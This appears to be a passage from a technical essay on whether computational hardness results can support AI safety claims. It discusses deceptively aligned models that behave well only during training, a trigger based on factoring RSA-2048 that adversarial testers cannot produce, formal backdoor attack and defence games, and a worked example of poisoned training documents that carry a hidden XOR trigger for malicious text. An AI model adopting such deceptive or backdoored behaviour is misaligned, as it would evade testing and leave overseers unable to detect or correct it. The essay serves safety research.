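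| Way around a hard problem | Example in the essay | Would it help Dr. Ingenia? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an approximate answer | A tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05 percent of the shortest | No, the theorem already allows results barely above chance |
| Use randomness | Algorithms that are occasionally wrong | No, the theorem covers them |
| Solve typical or special cases | An exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities | Yes, if human data are an easy case |
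| Change the problem | Lines on a warehouse floor that guide robots | Yes, for instance with worked solutions in the data |
| Use faster or more machines | Specialized chips and supercomputers | Yes, if the cost at the required size is within reach |

The last row is weaker than the essay suggests. Gwern writes that better code and hardware can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude and so multiply the size of the problem an agent can solve. That is true if the running time is polynomial. A thousandfold speedup allows inputs 32 times as long if the running time is $n^2$, but only ten bits longer if it is $2^n$.

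Gwern also disputes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. A chess program that wins 94 percent of its games against Magnus Carlsen, Gwern calculates, would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

Some readers think this goes too far, because complexity often does predict how hard a problem is in practice. Sorting a list takes about $n \log n$ steps and is easy, while simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer is believed to take exponential time and is hard. They think the best guide is how much computation an approximate answer takes in the average case. One reader who had said that complexity classes are practically no evidence later withdrew the claim. Another noted that quantum computers are a poor example for Gwern's discussion of constant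 factors, because their operations are much slower and their advantage lies in how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem.

The sorting example works because it relies on an upper bound, which holds for every list. A worst-case hardness result shows only that some inputs are hard, so predicting how much computation a particular input needs takes more evidence. Chemists have such evidence for quantum simulation, since exact simulation of large molecules is still out of reach even though computing power per dollar has, by Naam's estimate, grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s. For learning from examples, the evidence is mixed, because the general problem that van Rooij and colleagues prove hard includes tasks as easy as judging an image's brightness and as hard as breaking encryption.

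## Deceptive behaviour and triggers that are hard to compute

Alignment researchers worry most about a model that behaves well during training but not afterwards. A hardness theorem showing that training can't produce such a model would be the most valuable application of the safety argument.

The standard account is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It considers a trained network that pursues an objective of its own, which may differ from the one that training rewards. Such a network is *deceptively aligned* if it does well on the training objective only as a means to its own, because doing badly would lead training to change it. This requires three things:

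1. The network's objective extends beyond the next update of its weights.
2. The network has some model of what training selects for.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

In a toy example, training rewards a robot for reaching corner A of a small grid, while the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot goes through two training episodes, then three episodes without updates. If it heads for B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A in both training episodes, it can reach B in all three later ones.

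A robot that couldn't tell the episodes apart would do best by going to B at random, somewhat more than half the time. Under the example's rules, this gives about 1.1 visits on average. Recognizing the end of training helps the robot a lot, but isn't strictly necessary for the misbehaviour.

### Why training might favour it

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* makes the case that deception is the default outcome. The argument that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) favours it goes roughly like this:

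1. Many different objectives would lead a capable network to do well in training as a means to something else. Very few are the training objective itself. So among networks with perfect training scores, deceptive ones are probably more numerous.
2. SGD corrects a network's objective only on examples where that objective leads to a worse answer. Once it agrees with the training objective in 99 percent of cases, corrections come a hundredth as often.
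3. Meanwhile, better knowledge of the world, including how training works, keeps improving the network's predictions, so SGD keeps adding it.
4. If the network understands its training before SGD has finished correcting its objective, it starts to do well for instrumental reasons, and the corrections stop.

This argument is about rates, and like many hardness theorems it doesn't specify constants. In the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on, a disagreement on one token in a million would still occur 33 million times. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether that is enough to correct the objective first. Critics also object that a network starts training with no long-term objective. Planning for the distant future takes sophisticated reasoning, and training on immediate rewards does little to develop it.

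Deception also takes extra computation, since the network has to look for opportunities to misbehave as well as do its task. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear how much extra, but think it could be a small amount on complex tasks. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's case, accepts that deceptive models are slower but argues that they are simpler, which would favour them in training. It adds that pushing models to use less computation probably wouldn't be competitive.

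### The limits of a single pass

One argument against deception is closer to a hardness result. A Transformer computes each token in a single *forward pass* through a fixed number of layers. If a model has to keep its deceptive reasoning out of the text it writes, that reasoning must fit into one pass. But multiplying two $N$-digit numbers takes more additions as $N$ grows, and models fail at long multiplication in one pass, even though training rewards multiplication far more directly than deception. According to this argument, training therefore can't teach a model to scheme within one pass either.

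We can conclude little from the growth in $N$, because additions can run in parallel. Circuits of a fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length if their gates can take majority votes over many inputs and the number of gates grows with the length of the numbers. The failure that Bai and colleagues studied with four-digit numbers came from the training method, since the same small network learned the task perfectly when they trained it differently.

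Deceptive reasoning may also be much shorter than multiplication. Reasoning such as "good behaviour now leads to deployment, and deployment gives me more freedom, so I should behave well" takes a fixed number of steps, about half a dozen. Language models already predict what a deceitful character will say next without writing out the character's reasoning. This is some evidence that reasoning of this length fits into a single forward pass, though a model that can predict a deceitful character's words isn't necessarily deceptive itself.

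The same critics point out that nobody expects a network that labels regions of images to turn deceptive, however large it gets. They also doubt that training builds complicated machinery that stays unused until deployment. The usual reply is that a network that plans towards an objective would use this machinery throughout training, and the same planning would lead to different actions once the situation changed. The dispute is therefore about whether training produces such planning, which depends little on the number of layers.

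### What exactly would have to be hard

To apply a hardness theorem to deception, someone would have to name a family of functions and a size parameter. Deception isn't a single function, so the candidates depend on which part of it is supposed to be hard:

| Part of the behaviour | Possible size parameter | Closest hardness result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing that training is over | Number of features that matter together | Sparse parity, if no feature is informative by itself |
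| Knowing what training rewards | Length of a description of the objective | None |
| Working out that good behaviour pays for now | Number of reasoning steps | Experiments on composed tasks |
| Checking a cryptographic condition | Length of the key | Factoring, which makes the input hard to find |

Sparse parity is a poor model of recognizing deployment. Hubinger and colleagues mention training in a simulation and deploying in the real world. These settings probably differ in many ways, and each difference alone would help a model tell them apart.

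A deeper mismatch is that the target labels the training data in every theorem about parities or hidden networks, while nothing in ordinary training labels any example "misbehave here". The lack of such labels doesn't rule out deception at any size, because models can learn more than the specific examples they are given. They correctly answer sums that never appeared in their training data, for instance, because they learned something more general. Deceptive alignment is a hypothesis about what a model generalizes to, and the hardness theorems covered so far don't address that.

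There doesn't seem to be any theorem showing that deceptive alignment is hard to learn. The nearest attempt concerns small circuits. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* examines Paul Christiano's conjecture that the fastest program for a task is never deceptive. It argues that the conjecture fails if the fastest way to solve some set of natural tasks is to run machine learning internally, and that learning produces deceptive behaviour on one of them. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to deception, so it would work for other traits too. Even if the conjecture were true, it would apply to the smallest possible circuits, which gradient descent doesn't search for.

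Other lower bounds concern the difficulty of alignment. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary of two papers for the AAAI 2026 conference, reports that aligning a system to all human values is intractable and that reward hacking, where a system scores well in unintended ways, is inevitable for bounded agents in large state spaces. These results give no reason to expect a trained model to be safe.

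### A trigger that testers can't produce

RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number that nobody is known to have factored. Christiano used it in a thought experiment about *adversarial training*, in which a second system searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that training can penalize them. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. The second system could understand the model perfectly and still not find an input that makes it misbehave. Yet someone may factor the number one day, and the model would then misbehave when given the factors.

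The model only has to multiply two numbers of about 309 digits and compare the product with a stored number, which takes about a million one-bit multiplications. Finding the factors of the stored number is much harder. NIST rates a key as long as the stored number at 112 bits of security, or about $2^{112}$ operations, and a random guess at a 1,024-bit factor succeeds about once in $2^{1022}$ tries.

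This reverses the role of hardness in the safety argument. The model computes an easy function, while whoever tests it faces the hard problem, so making the problem harder only makes the bad behaviour harder to find. If budgets start at $2^{89}$ operations and grow fivefold a year, and algorithms don't improve, a problem that takes $2^{112}$ operations stays out of reach for about ten years, and tests during that time would not find the behaviour.

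Once the factors become public, testers can use them too, so the trigger no longer hides the deceptive behaviour. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and calls the example contrived, but still treats RSA-2048 as the worst case of a general problem. The post argues that the future will contain situations nobody can simulate today, and that a method that could handle RSA-2048 would probably handle milder cases. According to the post, an action is harder to judge now when its consequences depend on a state of the world that the overseers can't yet simulate.

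The thought experiment assumes that the model exists, so it doesn't show that training would produce one. No training example contains the factors, so misbehaving on them doesn't change the training loss, and the gradient doesn't push the model towards or away from such a trigger. A model would have to arrive at the trigger through a more general objective and its own reasoning, which leaves open whether training produces deceptive alignment.

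The check might also be difficult for a network to carry out in one pass. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 products of digits, while multiplying two 309-digit numbers involves about 95,000. The check is trivial with written steps or a computer program. A model that acted on any report that someone had factored RSA-2048 wouldn't need to multiply, but testers could then easily produce the trigger by writing a false report.

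Testers who can edit the network can also try to find the part that checks for the trigger, change its result from "no" to "yes", and observe what the network does. This method depends on how well they can interpret the network's internals.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of problem into a formal game. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger and almost the same everywhere else. In the analogy with deception, the original model is cooperative, the backdoored one is deceptive, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves.

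The game uses a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs and a small number $\varepsilon$:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
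4. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each half of the time, and has to say which.

The defender may read the function's full description and run it on other inputs. Giving the defender a particular input to judge matters, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone who examines only the model. The trigger must also be random, because an attacker who could choose it would pick two functions that differ only on that input and call either one the original, and no defender could do better than random guessing.

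Without limits on the defender's computation, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The proof gives explicit constants, with some defender winning with probability at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and no defender able to guarantee more than $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, or $\tfrac{1}{2}$ if that is larger, since guessing wins half the time.

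The winning defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, records the given function's outputs, and learns a new function from these examples. This sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input where the original and the backdoored function differ, so the new function usually behaves like the original. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority output of the learned functions on the suspect input. If the majority output differs from the given function's, the defender reports a backdoor.

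Because the constants are known, the theorem applies at a fixed size. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion piece from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, takes a network's VC dimension to be similar to its number of parameters. For 99 percent confidence, leaving aside a small risk that more votes can reduce, the formulas give:

| Class | VC dimension | Defence guaranteed if the functions differ on at most | Defence impossible if they may differ on more than | Examples per vote |
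|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parities on 100 bits | 100 | 1 input in 150,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Networks the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ | 1 in $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 1 in $8 \times 10^{13}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{14}$ |

ARC argues that $\varepsilon$ would be small in practice, because training would remove a difference that came up often. The theorem's constants make this less reassuring. If a model misbehaved on none of its 33 trillion training tokens, and each token counted as an independent input, its rate of misbehaviour would be below about 1 in $10^{13}$ with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the theorem guarantees the best defender a success rate somewhere between 50 and 93 percent. Guaranteeing 99 percent success would require about 220 times as many tokens without misbehaviour.

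The defence also requires a lot of computation. The learning method in the proof takes exponential time. Even if ordinary training could replace it, the proof's formula requires 922 votes, and each new network would need about 15 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data. By the usual formula, that comes to about $2^{97}$ operations, over 200 times the estimate for Grok 4.

### Efficient learning gives an efficient defence

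Christiano and colleagues then require the defender to run in polynomial time. A class of functions is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in it to low error from random examples, whatever their distribution. They prove that every such class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learner to produce the votes.

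For parities, this works at realistic sizes. At 100 bits, a defender using Gaussian elimination needs about 28 million examples in total, which an ordinary computer can process easily. "Learnable" here means learnable by some efficient algorithm, not necessarily one resembling gradient descent. For other classes, the theorem is asymptotic. It guarantees a defence when $\varepsilon$ is below one over some unspecified polynomial, so applying it to a particular model requires knowing how much data and computation an actual learner needs.

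The result also implies that a class with no efficient defence has no efficient learner. This doesn't show that training can't produce a backdoor that nobody can detect efficiently, for the same reasons that earlier versions of the safety argument fail. A class that is hard to learn can have easy members, and both "efficiently" and "hard" describe how the required computation grows with problem size, not how much is required at a fixed size.

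A class of functions can also be hard to learn without allowing a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues construct such a class from $2^n$ random functions on $n$ bits. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the class contains no near-copy of the original function for an attacker to substitute.

### An attack that relies on cryptography

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is roughly as expressive as neural networks. They assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This kind of obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits of the same size it came from.

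The original function in their construction is an obfuscated circuit whose answers look random to anyone without its secret $n$-bit key. The backdoored function gives the opposite answer on the trigger and the same answer everywhere else. Since every answer looks random, the reversed answer doesn't look unusual, and obfuscation hides the change in the circuit. A polynomial-time defender can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the function is backdoored.

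This theorem, too, is asymptotic. If $n = 20$, a defender who knows the construction can try all of the roughly one million keys, find the one that matches the circuit on a few dozen other inputs, and compute the correct answer on the suspect input. At $n = 128$, the same search takes at least $2^{128}$ operations, far more than anyone could run. How large $n$ must be to stop a defender in practice depends on the concrete security of the obfuscator and the pseudorandom function, which the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem also allows the obfuscated circuit to be larger than the original by any polynomial factor, so it doesn't establish how big an undetectable backdoor has to be.

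Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this construction, as both the paper and ARC's companion piece acknowledge. Both describe it as much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, because people still understand little about how such networks work internally.

### Reading the mechanism

A defender can sometimes do better by looking at how a function reaches its answer. A *decision tree* checks one input bit after another until it arrives at a leaf, which holds the answer. For uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues detect backdoors in such trees by following the suspect input to its leaf and counting the bits checked on the way:

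- A leaf that the tree reaches after checking $D$ different bits receives a fraction $2^{-D}$ of all inputs.
- If two trees disagree on the trigger, they disagree wherever the two leaves it reaches overlap, so that overlap must be tiny.
- A random trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original tree, so its leaf in the backdoored tree has to be deep.

For trees with 1,000 leaves and 99 percent confidence, the defender flags any input for which the tree reads 17 or more bits. This catches backdoors that affect fewer than one input in 10 billion, and the guarantee has no hidden constants. The check takes about as long as running the tree once, whereas a defence based on learning needs many examples.

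Extending this to other functions is difficult. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, yet every gate in it receives every pattern of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. A defender who looked for unusual activity at individual gates would find none.

Christiano and colleagues have more hope for *mechanistic* defences against deception than for defences based on learning. Their game assumes a random trigger, while a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning. Relearning the model could also reproduce the deception, since similar training gave rise to it. A defence that identified how a model concludes that training is over might avoid both problems, but they have few examples of such defences.

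Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they can observe the whole training process. The corresponding information in the cryptographic construction would be the secret key, which makes the backdoor easy to spot. ARC now hopes to describe a model's internal algorithms as they form during training, flag deceptive alignment, and train against those flags. Under this plan, ARC would estimate the frequency of catastrophic behaviour, which matters for a trigger like RSA-2048 because no amount of ordinary testing would include it.

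## How to test whether a bound constrains a given run

The table compares the cases. Its thresholds that depend on a training budget are for a run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, which, by the statistical query (SQ) counting argument, could rule out about $2^{85}$ candidates.

| Target | Size parameter | Value in practice | Threshold size | Algorithms covered | Success excluded | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
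| Parity of $k$ bits out of $n$ | $n$ and $k$ | 30 and 4 in the main experiments | 12 bits out of 1,000 | SQ | Advantage of 1 in 4,000 | Proven |
| Parity of any subset of $n$ bits | $n$ | Unknown | About 86 bits | SQ | Advantage of 1 in 4,000 | Proven |
| Hidden one-layer network | Relevant inputs | Unknown | 12 inputs out of 1,000 | SQ | Advantage of 1 in 4,000 | Proven |
| Parity with written steps | $n$ | 128 bits | None, since the cost is polynomial | – | – | Proven learnable |
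| Learning with errors | Dimension, modulus, nonzero entries | 512 entries, about 350 nonzero (Kyber) | Unknown; attacks reach 6 or 7 nonzero | All efficient algorithms | Finding the secret | Conjectured |
| Speck cipher | Rounds | 22 | Unknown; networks reach 9 | All practical attacks | Any usable advantage | Conjectured |
| Factoring an RSA number | Key length | 2,048 bits, or $2^{112}$ operations | Unknown | Best known classical methods | Finding the factors | Conjectured |
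| Human-like behaviour | Length of the situation | Up to a million tokens | Unknown | All efficient algorithms | Any non-negligible advantage | Conditional, with a gap in the proof |
| Detecting an obfuscated backdoor | Key length | No known example | Unknown | All efficient defenders | Any non-negligible advantage | Conditional |

Deceptive alignment has no row in the table because no theorem shows that it is hard to learn. Multiplication and the other composed tasks are also missing because the evidence on them is mostly experimental.

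The proven lower bounds apply only to statistical query (SQ) algorithms and to a target drawn at random from a large family. They give a numerical threshold because the family can be counted exactly. The results that cover every efficient algorithm depend on a conjecture, and so far none of them gives a threshold.

The column of practical values has a different problem, which is that some of the sizes are unknown. A designer chooses the size of a cipher or key, but nobody has measured how many bits are involved in a behaviour that a model might have learned in training.

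### Seven questions, in order

It makes sense to start with the questions that are cheap to answer and most often sink the argument:

1. Does the behaviour require the hard function? Look for an easier rule that would do the same harm.
2. Does the theorem cover this data and this training procedure? Check the distribution of inputs, what the labels reveal, how the target was chosen and whether the learner sees only averages.
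3. What is the size parameter, and what is its value here?
4. Are the constants known? If they aren't, the theorem gives no threshold, and the cost has to come from measurements.
5. Does the required cost exceed the budget, and by how many bits? A margin smaller than the error in the estimates is no margin.
6. What partial success remains possible?
7. When does the margin run out for later models?

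The accuracy a bound rules out can depend on its size parameter. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) uses a family of two-layer networks in which a larger $k$ makes learning harder, but the bound excludes only errors below about $1/k^6$, which is one in a million for $k = 10$ and a constant of 1. Someone who raises $k$ until the bound exceeds the run's budget therefore gets a bound that rules out only smaller errors.

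### A trigger that depends on an XOR

Suppose someone may have planted documents in the training data of a model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's budget. Each planted document starts with $n$ tokens that each supply one random bit, for instance whether the token is in capitals. A rare code phrase comes next. The text after the phrase is malicious if the XOR of the bits at $k$ secret positions is 1, and harmless otherwise. The developer claims that, because parity is hard to learn, the model has not learned this trigger rule.

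The claim has a problem at the first question. A model that learned the phrase but nothing about the XOR would predict the planted documents best by giving each continuation a probability of one half, so it would write malicious text in about half of its responses to the phrase. Hardness can support only the narrower claim that nobody can use the capitals to control when the model writes malicious text.

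For that narrower claim, the theorem assumes random bits, randomly chosen positions, labels that reveal only the final XOR, and a learner that receives only averages. Whether the last condition holds depends on how common the planted documents are. If every document in the corpus is planted, a batch contains many thousands of them at $n = 1{,}000$, and the SQ model is a reasonable description. If one document in a million is planted, one appears only about every eleven updates. The gradient then reflects single documents, which the SQ model leaves out.

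The finite-sample version of the gradient bound has the same problem. Kim and Suzuki use the fact that on a training set of $N$ examples with $d$ bits, different parities can correlate by up to about $\sqrt{4d/N}$. If the whole corpus consisted of 1,000-token documents planted with the rule, there would be 33 billion of them, and for 1,000 bits this limit would be 0.00035. If only one in a million of those documents were planted, there would be 33,000, and the limit would be 0.35. Rare planting makes the rule harder to learn in practice, but it also means the theorem no longer applies to the run.

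The calculation below assumes that every document is planted. The size parameters are then $n$ and $k$, which give $\binom{n}{k}$ candidate rules. The middle column uses the single-neuron estimate from the section on frontier budgets, with one example for every $n$ tokens.

| Context length $n$ | Largest $k$ that gradient descent might well find | Smallest $k$ that the bound excludes |
|---|---|---|
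| 100 | 7 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 million | 2 | 5 |

With 1,000 tokens, the developer's claim holds for $k = 12$ under the theorem's assumptions and probably fails for $k = 4$. For $k$ from 5 to 11, the claim may well be true, but the bound doesn't establish it. In the first row, the bound also stops applying above $k = 69$, because there are as many ways to choose 70 positions out of 100 as to choose 30.

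At $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 12$, there are about $2^{91}$ candidates, so the margin is 5 bits, or a factor of about 40. This margin is thin because the SQ count is approximate by a small factor and treats random sampling error as worst-case error. At $k = 14$, the margin is about 18 bits, which would be much harder to attribute to these approximations.

The bound at $k = 12$ rules out partial success with an advantage of about 1 in 4,000. Ruling out an advantage of one in a million takes $k = 14$. Either bound is more than enough to rule out an attacker reliably switching the behaviour on and off.

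The claim about this model stays valid unless someone trains the model further. For successors whose budgets grow by 2.3 bits a year, the margin lasts a little over two years at $k = 12$ and about 23 years at $k = 20$.

### What would overturn the claim

The most fragile assumption is that the documents reveal only the final XOR. Suppose the planted documents also include the running result, one relevant position at a time. For $k = 12$ there are 11 steps, each combining two of at most 1,010 earlier entries. That gives about 510,000 possible pairs per step and 5.6 million in total, or about $2^{22}$ instead of $2^{91}$. The 5-bit margin becomes a shortfall of more than 60 bits, and no plausible value of $k$ would restore the margin, because the number of pairs grows only in proportion to $k$.

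An attacker who wants the model to learn the trigger has a strong reason to include those steps, so the assumption is much safer for a rule that got into the corpus by accident than for one that was added deliberately.

The attacker also has to choose the positions at random, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out. If the attacker uses 12 consecutive tokens, there are only 989 candidates. The developer can't see which positions the attacker chose, so they can only guess that the choice was random.

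### When the constants are unknown

When a theorem leaves out the constants, researchers can instead measure the resources needed at several problem sizes and extrapolate. Physicists use a similar method called *finite-size scaling*. A phase transition, such as freezing, is perfectly sharp only in an infinite system, so they simulate systems of several sizes and study how the transition sharpens as the system grows.

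Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the method to *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples early and starts to get new ones right much later. They trained a small Transformer to add numbers modulo a prime $p$, as on a clock with $p$ hours. They treated $p$ as the size and kept the network and training settings fixed. Varying the width or depth instead would change the kind of learner along with the size of the problem. A test of a hardness claim should likewise vary the size of the target. As the researchers acknowledge, however, the fixed network would itself become the bottleneck if $p$ grew far enough.

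The next step is to measure training time at each size over many runs. Barak and colleagues report medians with 95 percent confidence intervals for their finer measurements of sparse parity. Where unlucky starting weights made training times vary widely, they report the 10th percentile, the time within which the fastest tenth of runs finished. The 10th percentile is the better figure for a safety claim, because one lucky run is enough to produce the behaviour.

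Targets of the same size can also differ in difficulty. *Salsa Fresca* (2024), a later version of the transformer attack on learning with errors, notes that performance varies between secrets with the same dimension, modulus and number of nonzero entries, so an average over targets can fail to show that a few are easy.

Here is how a fit would work for the unsettled part of the trigger example. Take $k = 6$, and suppose that experiments at $n$ = 20 to 80 give these results:

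- At $n = 40$, learning takes about $2^{25}$ examples.
- The number of examples grows like $n^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 5.0 \pm 0.3$.

Going from 40 to 1,000 takes 4.6 doublings, so the predicted requirement at 1,000 is $2^{25 + 4.6 \times 5.0}$, or about $2^{48}$ examples. The uncertainty in $\alpha$ adds an error of $4.6 \times 0.3$, or 1.4 bits either way. The corpus holds $2^{35}$ examples of 1,000 tokens, which is 13 bits short of the prediction. These inputs are invented, though they are close to what the single-neuron formula gives. Real measurements like these would give the claim decent support at $k = 6$, even though the theorem does not support it there.

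### Errors that the interval leaves out

The $\pm 0.3$ assumes that a power law is the right formula. For sparse parity the exponent rose at larger $n$, so extrapolation underestimated the training needed. Overestimating it is worse for safety. Suppose the training needed is proportional to $(n-5)^2$. It then rises 25-fold between $n$ = 10 and 30, and a power law fits this with an exponent of about 2.9. Extrapolating that power law from 30 to 1,000 would overestimate the training needed by a factor of about 18. Barak and colleagues allow for such an offset in their rough fits, but they use only three values of $n$, which is little data for testing the formula.

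A very large exponent is another warning that a power law may be the wrong fit. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) fitted a power law to a transition in networks with deleted connections and got an exponent of 8 or more in every setting. The paper interprets this as a sign of a different kind of transition, in which the relevant quantity doesn't follow a power law. Likewise, if the resources needed for learning grow as $2^n$, a power law fitted between $n = 10$ and $n = 20$ has an exponent of 10, and one fitted between $n = 20$ and $n = 40$ has an exponent of 20.

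It therefore helps to fit a rival formula with the same number of parameters. Bi and colleagues tested whether the fluctuations between runs keep growing with $p$, as they would at a real transition, or level off. Continued growth fit better by 11.4 points on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score for comparing fits. With larger primes and a finer grid, the difference rose to 16.8, which by the usual reading makes levelling off several thousand times less plausible. They tested only one simple formula for levelling off, so another might fit better.

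If theory predicts an exponent, the fit can also test that prediction. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) did this on a similar task with 350 runs, comparing a freely fitted exponent with one fixed by the theory. The exponent that best aligned the curves for different sizes was close to the predicted one. For sparse parity, the natural prediction to test is that the number of examples grows like $n^{k-1}$.

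### Limits that don't hold uniformly

Even a correct limit can be a poor guide near the threshold. Zhao describes this with a success rate $A_s(\lambda)$, where $s$ is the scale of the system and $\lambda$ is some condition of the task, such as the share of examples available for training. As $s$ grows, the curve approaches a step at a critical value $\lambda_c$, with failure on one side and success on the other. But the convergence isn't uniform. At every finite $s$, some values of $\lambda$ lie so close to $\lambda_c$ that the success rate is still far from the step. Near the threshold, Zhao proposes the form

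$$A_s(\lambda) \approx F\big((\lambda - \lambda_c)\,s^{1/\nu}\big) + s^{-\omega}\,G\big((\lambda - \lambda_c)\,s^{1/\nu}\big).$$

The functions $F$ and $G$ are the same at every scale. The exponent $\nu$ determines how fast the blurred region narrows, and $\omega$ determines how fast the remaining correction disappears. If $\nu = 2$, increasing $s$ a hundredfold makes the region ten times narrower. One can estimate $\lambda_c$ and $\nu$ by plotting the success rate against $(\lambda - \lambda_c)s^{1/\nu}$ and adjusting both until the curves for different sizes coincide. If no values make them coincide, the formula is wrong or the sizes are too small.

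In measurements by Bi and colleagues, the estimated threshold shifted when they used a finer grid and larger primes. The curves for different primes crossed at a training share of about 0.39 on the first grid and 0.418 on the finer one, and the spread of the crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019. A run with a training share of 0.40 would be above the threshold by the first estimate and below it by the second. A run that close to a threshold is not a sound basis for a safety claim, whichever side it appears to be on.

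Under a related rule from Zhao, for a finite model to have an ability, the errors from limited training, model size and data must together be smaller than the margin by which the ideal model succeeds. A claim that a model *lacks* an ability needs a similar comparison between the margin in bits and the errors in the budget, the constants and the fit. Zhao presents the formulas as schematic and says that proving such exponents for attention-based models beyond the simplest linear kind is an open problem.

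None of these checks protects against a change in the training recipe. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* gives an example at dimension 64, without data preprocessing. Transformers that saw 50 million examples twice each never recovered a secret with five nonzero bits. Transformers that saw 4 million examples 20 times each did recover one, at least when the equations contained no errors, even though they processed fewer examples in total (80 million instead of 100 million) and had less than a tenth as much distinct data. A scaling curve fitted to runs with little repetition would have made recovering that secret look infeasible, and its confidence interval would not have accounted for the effect of more repetition.
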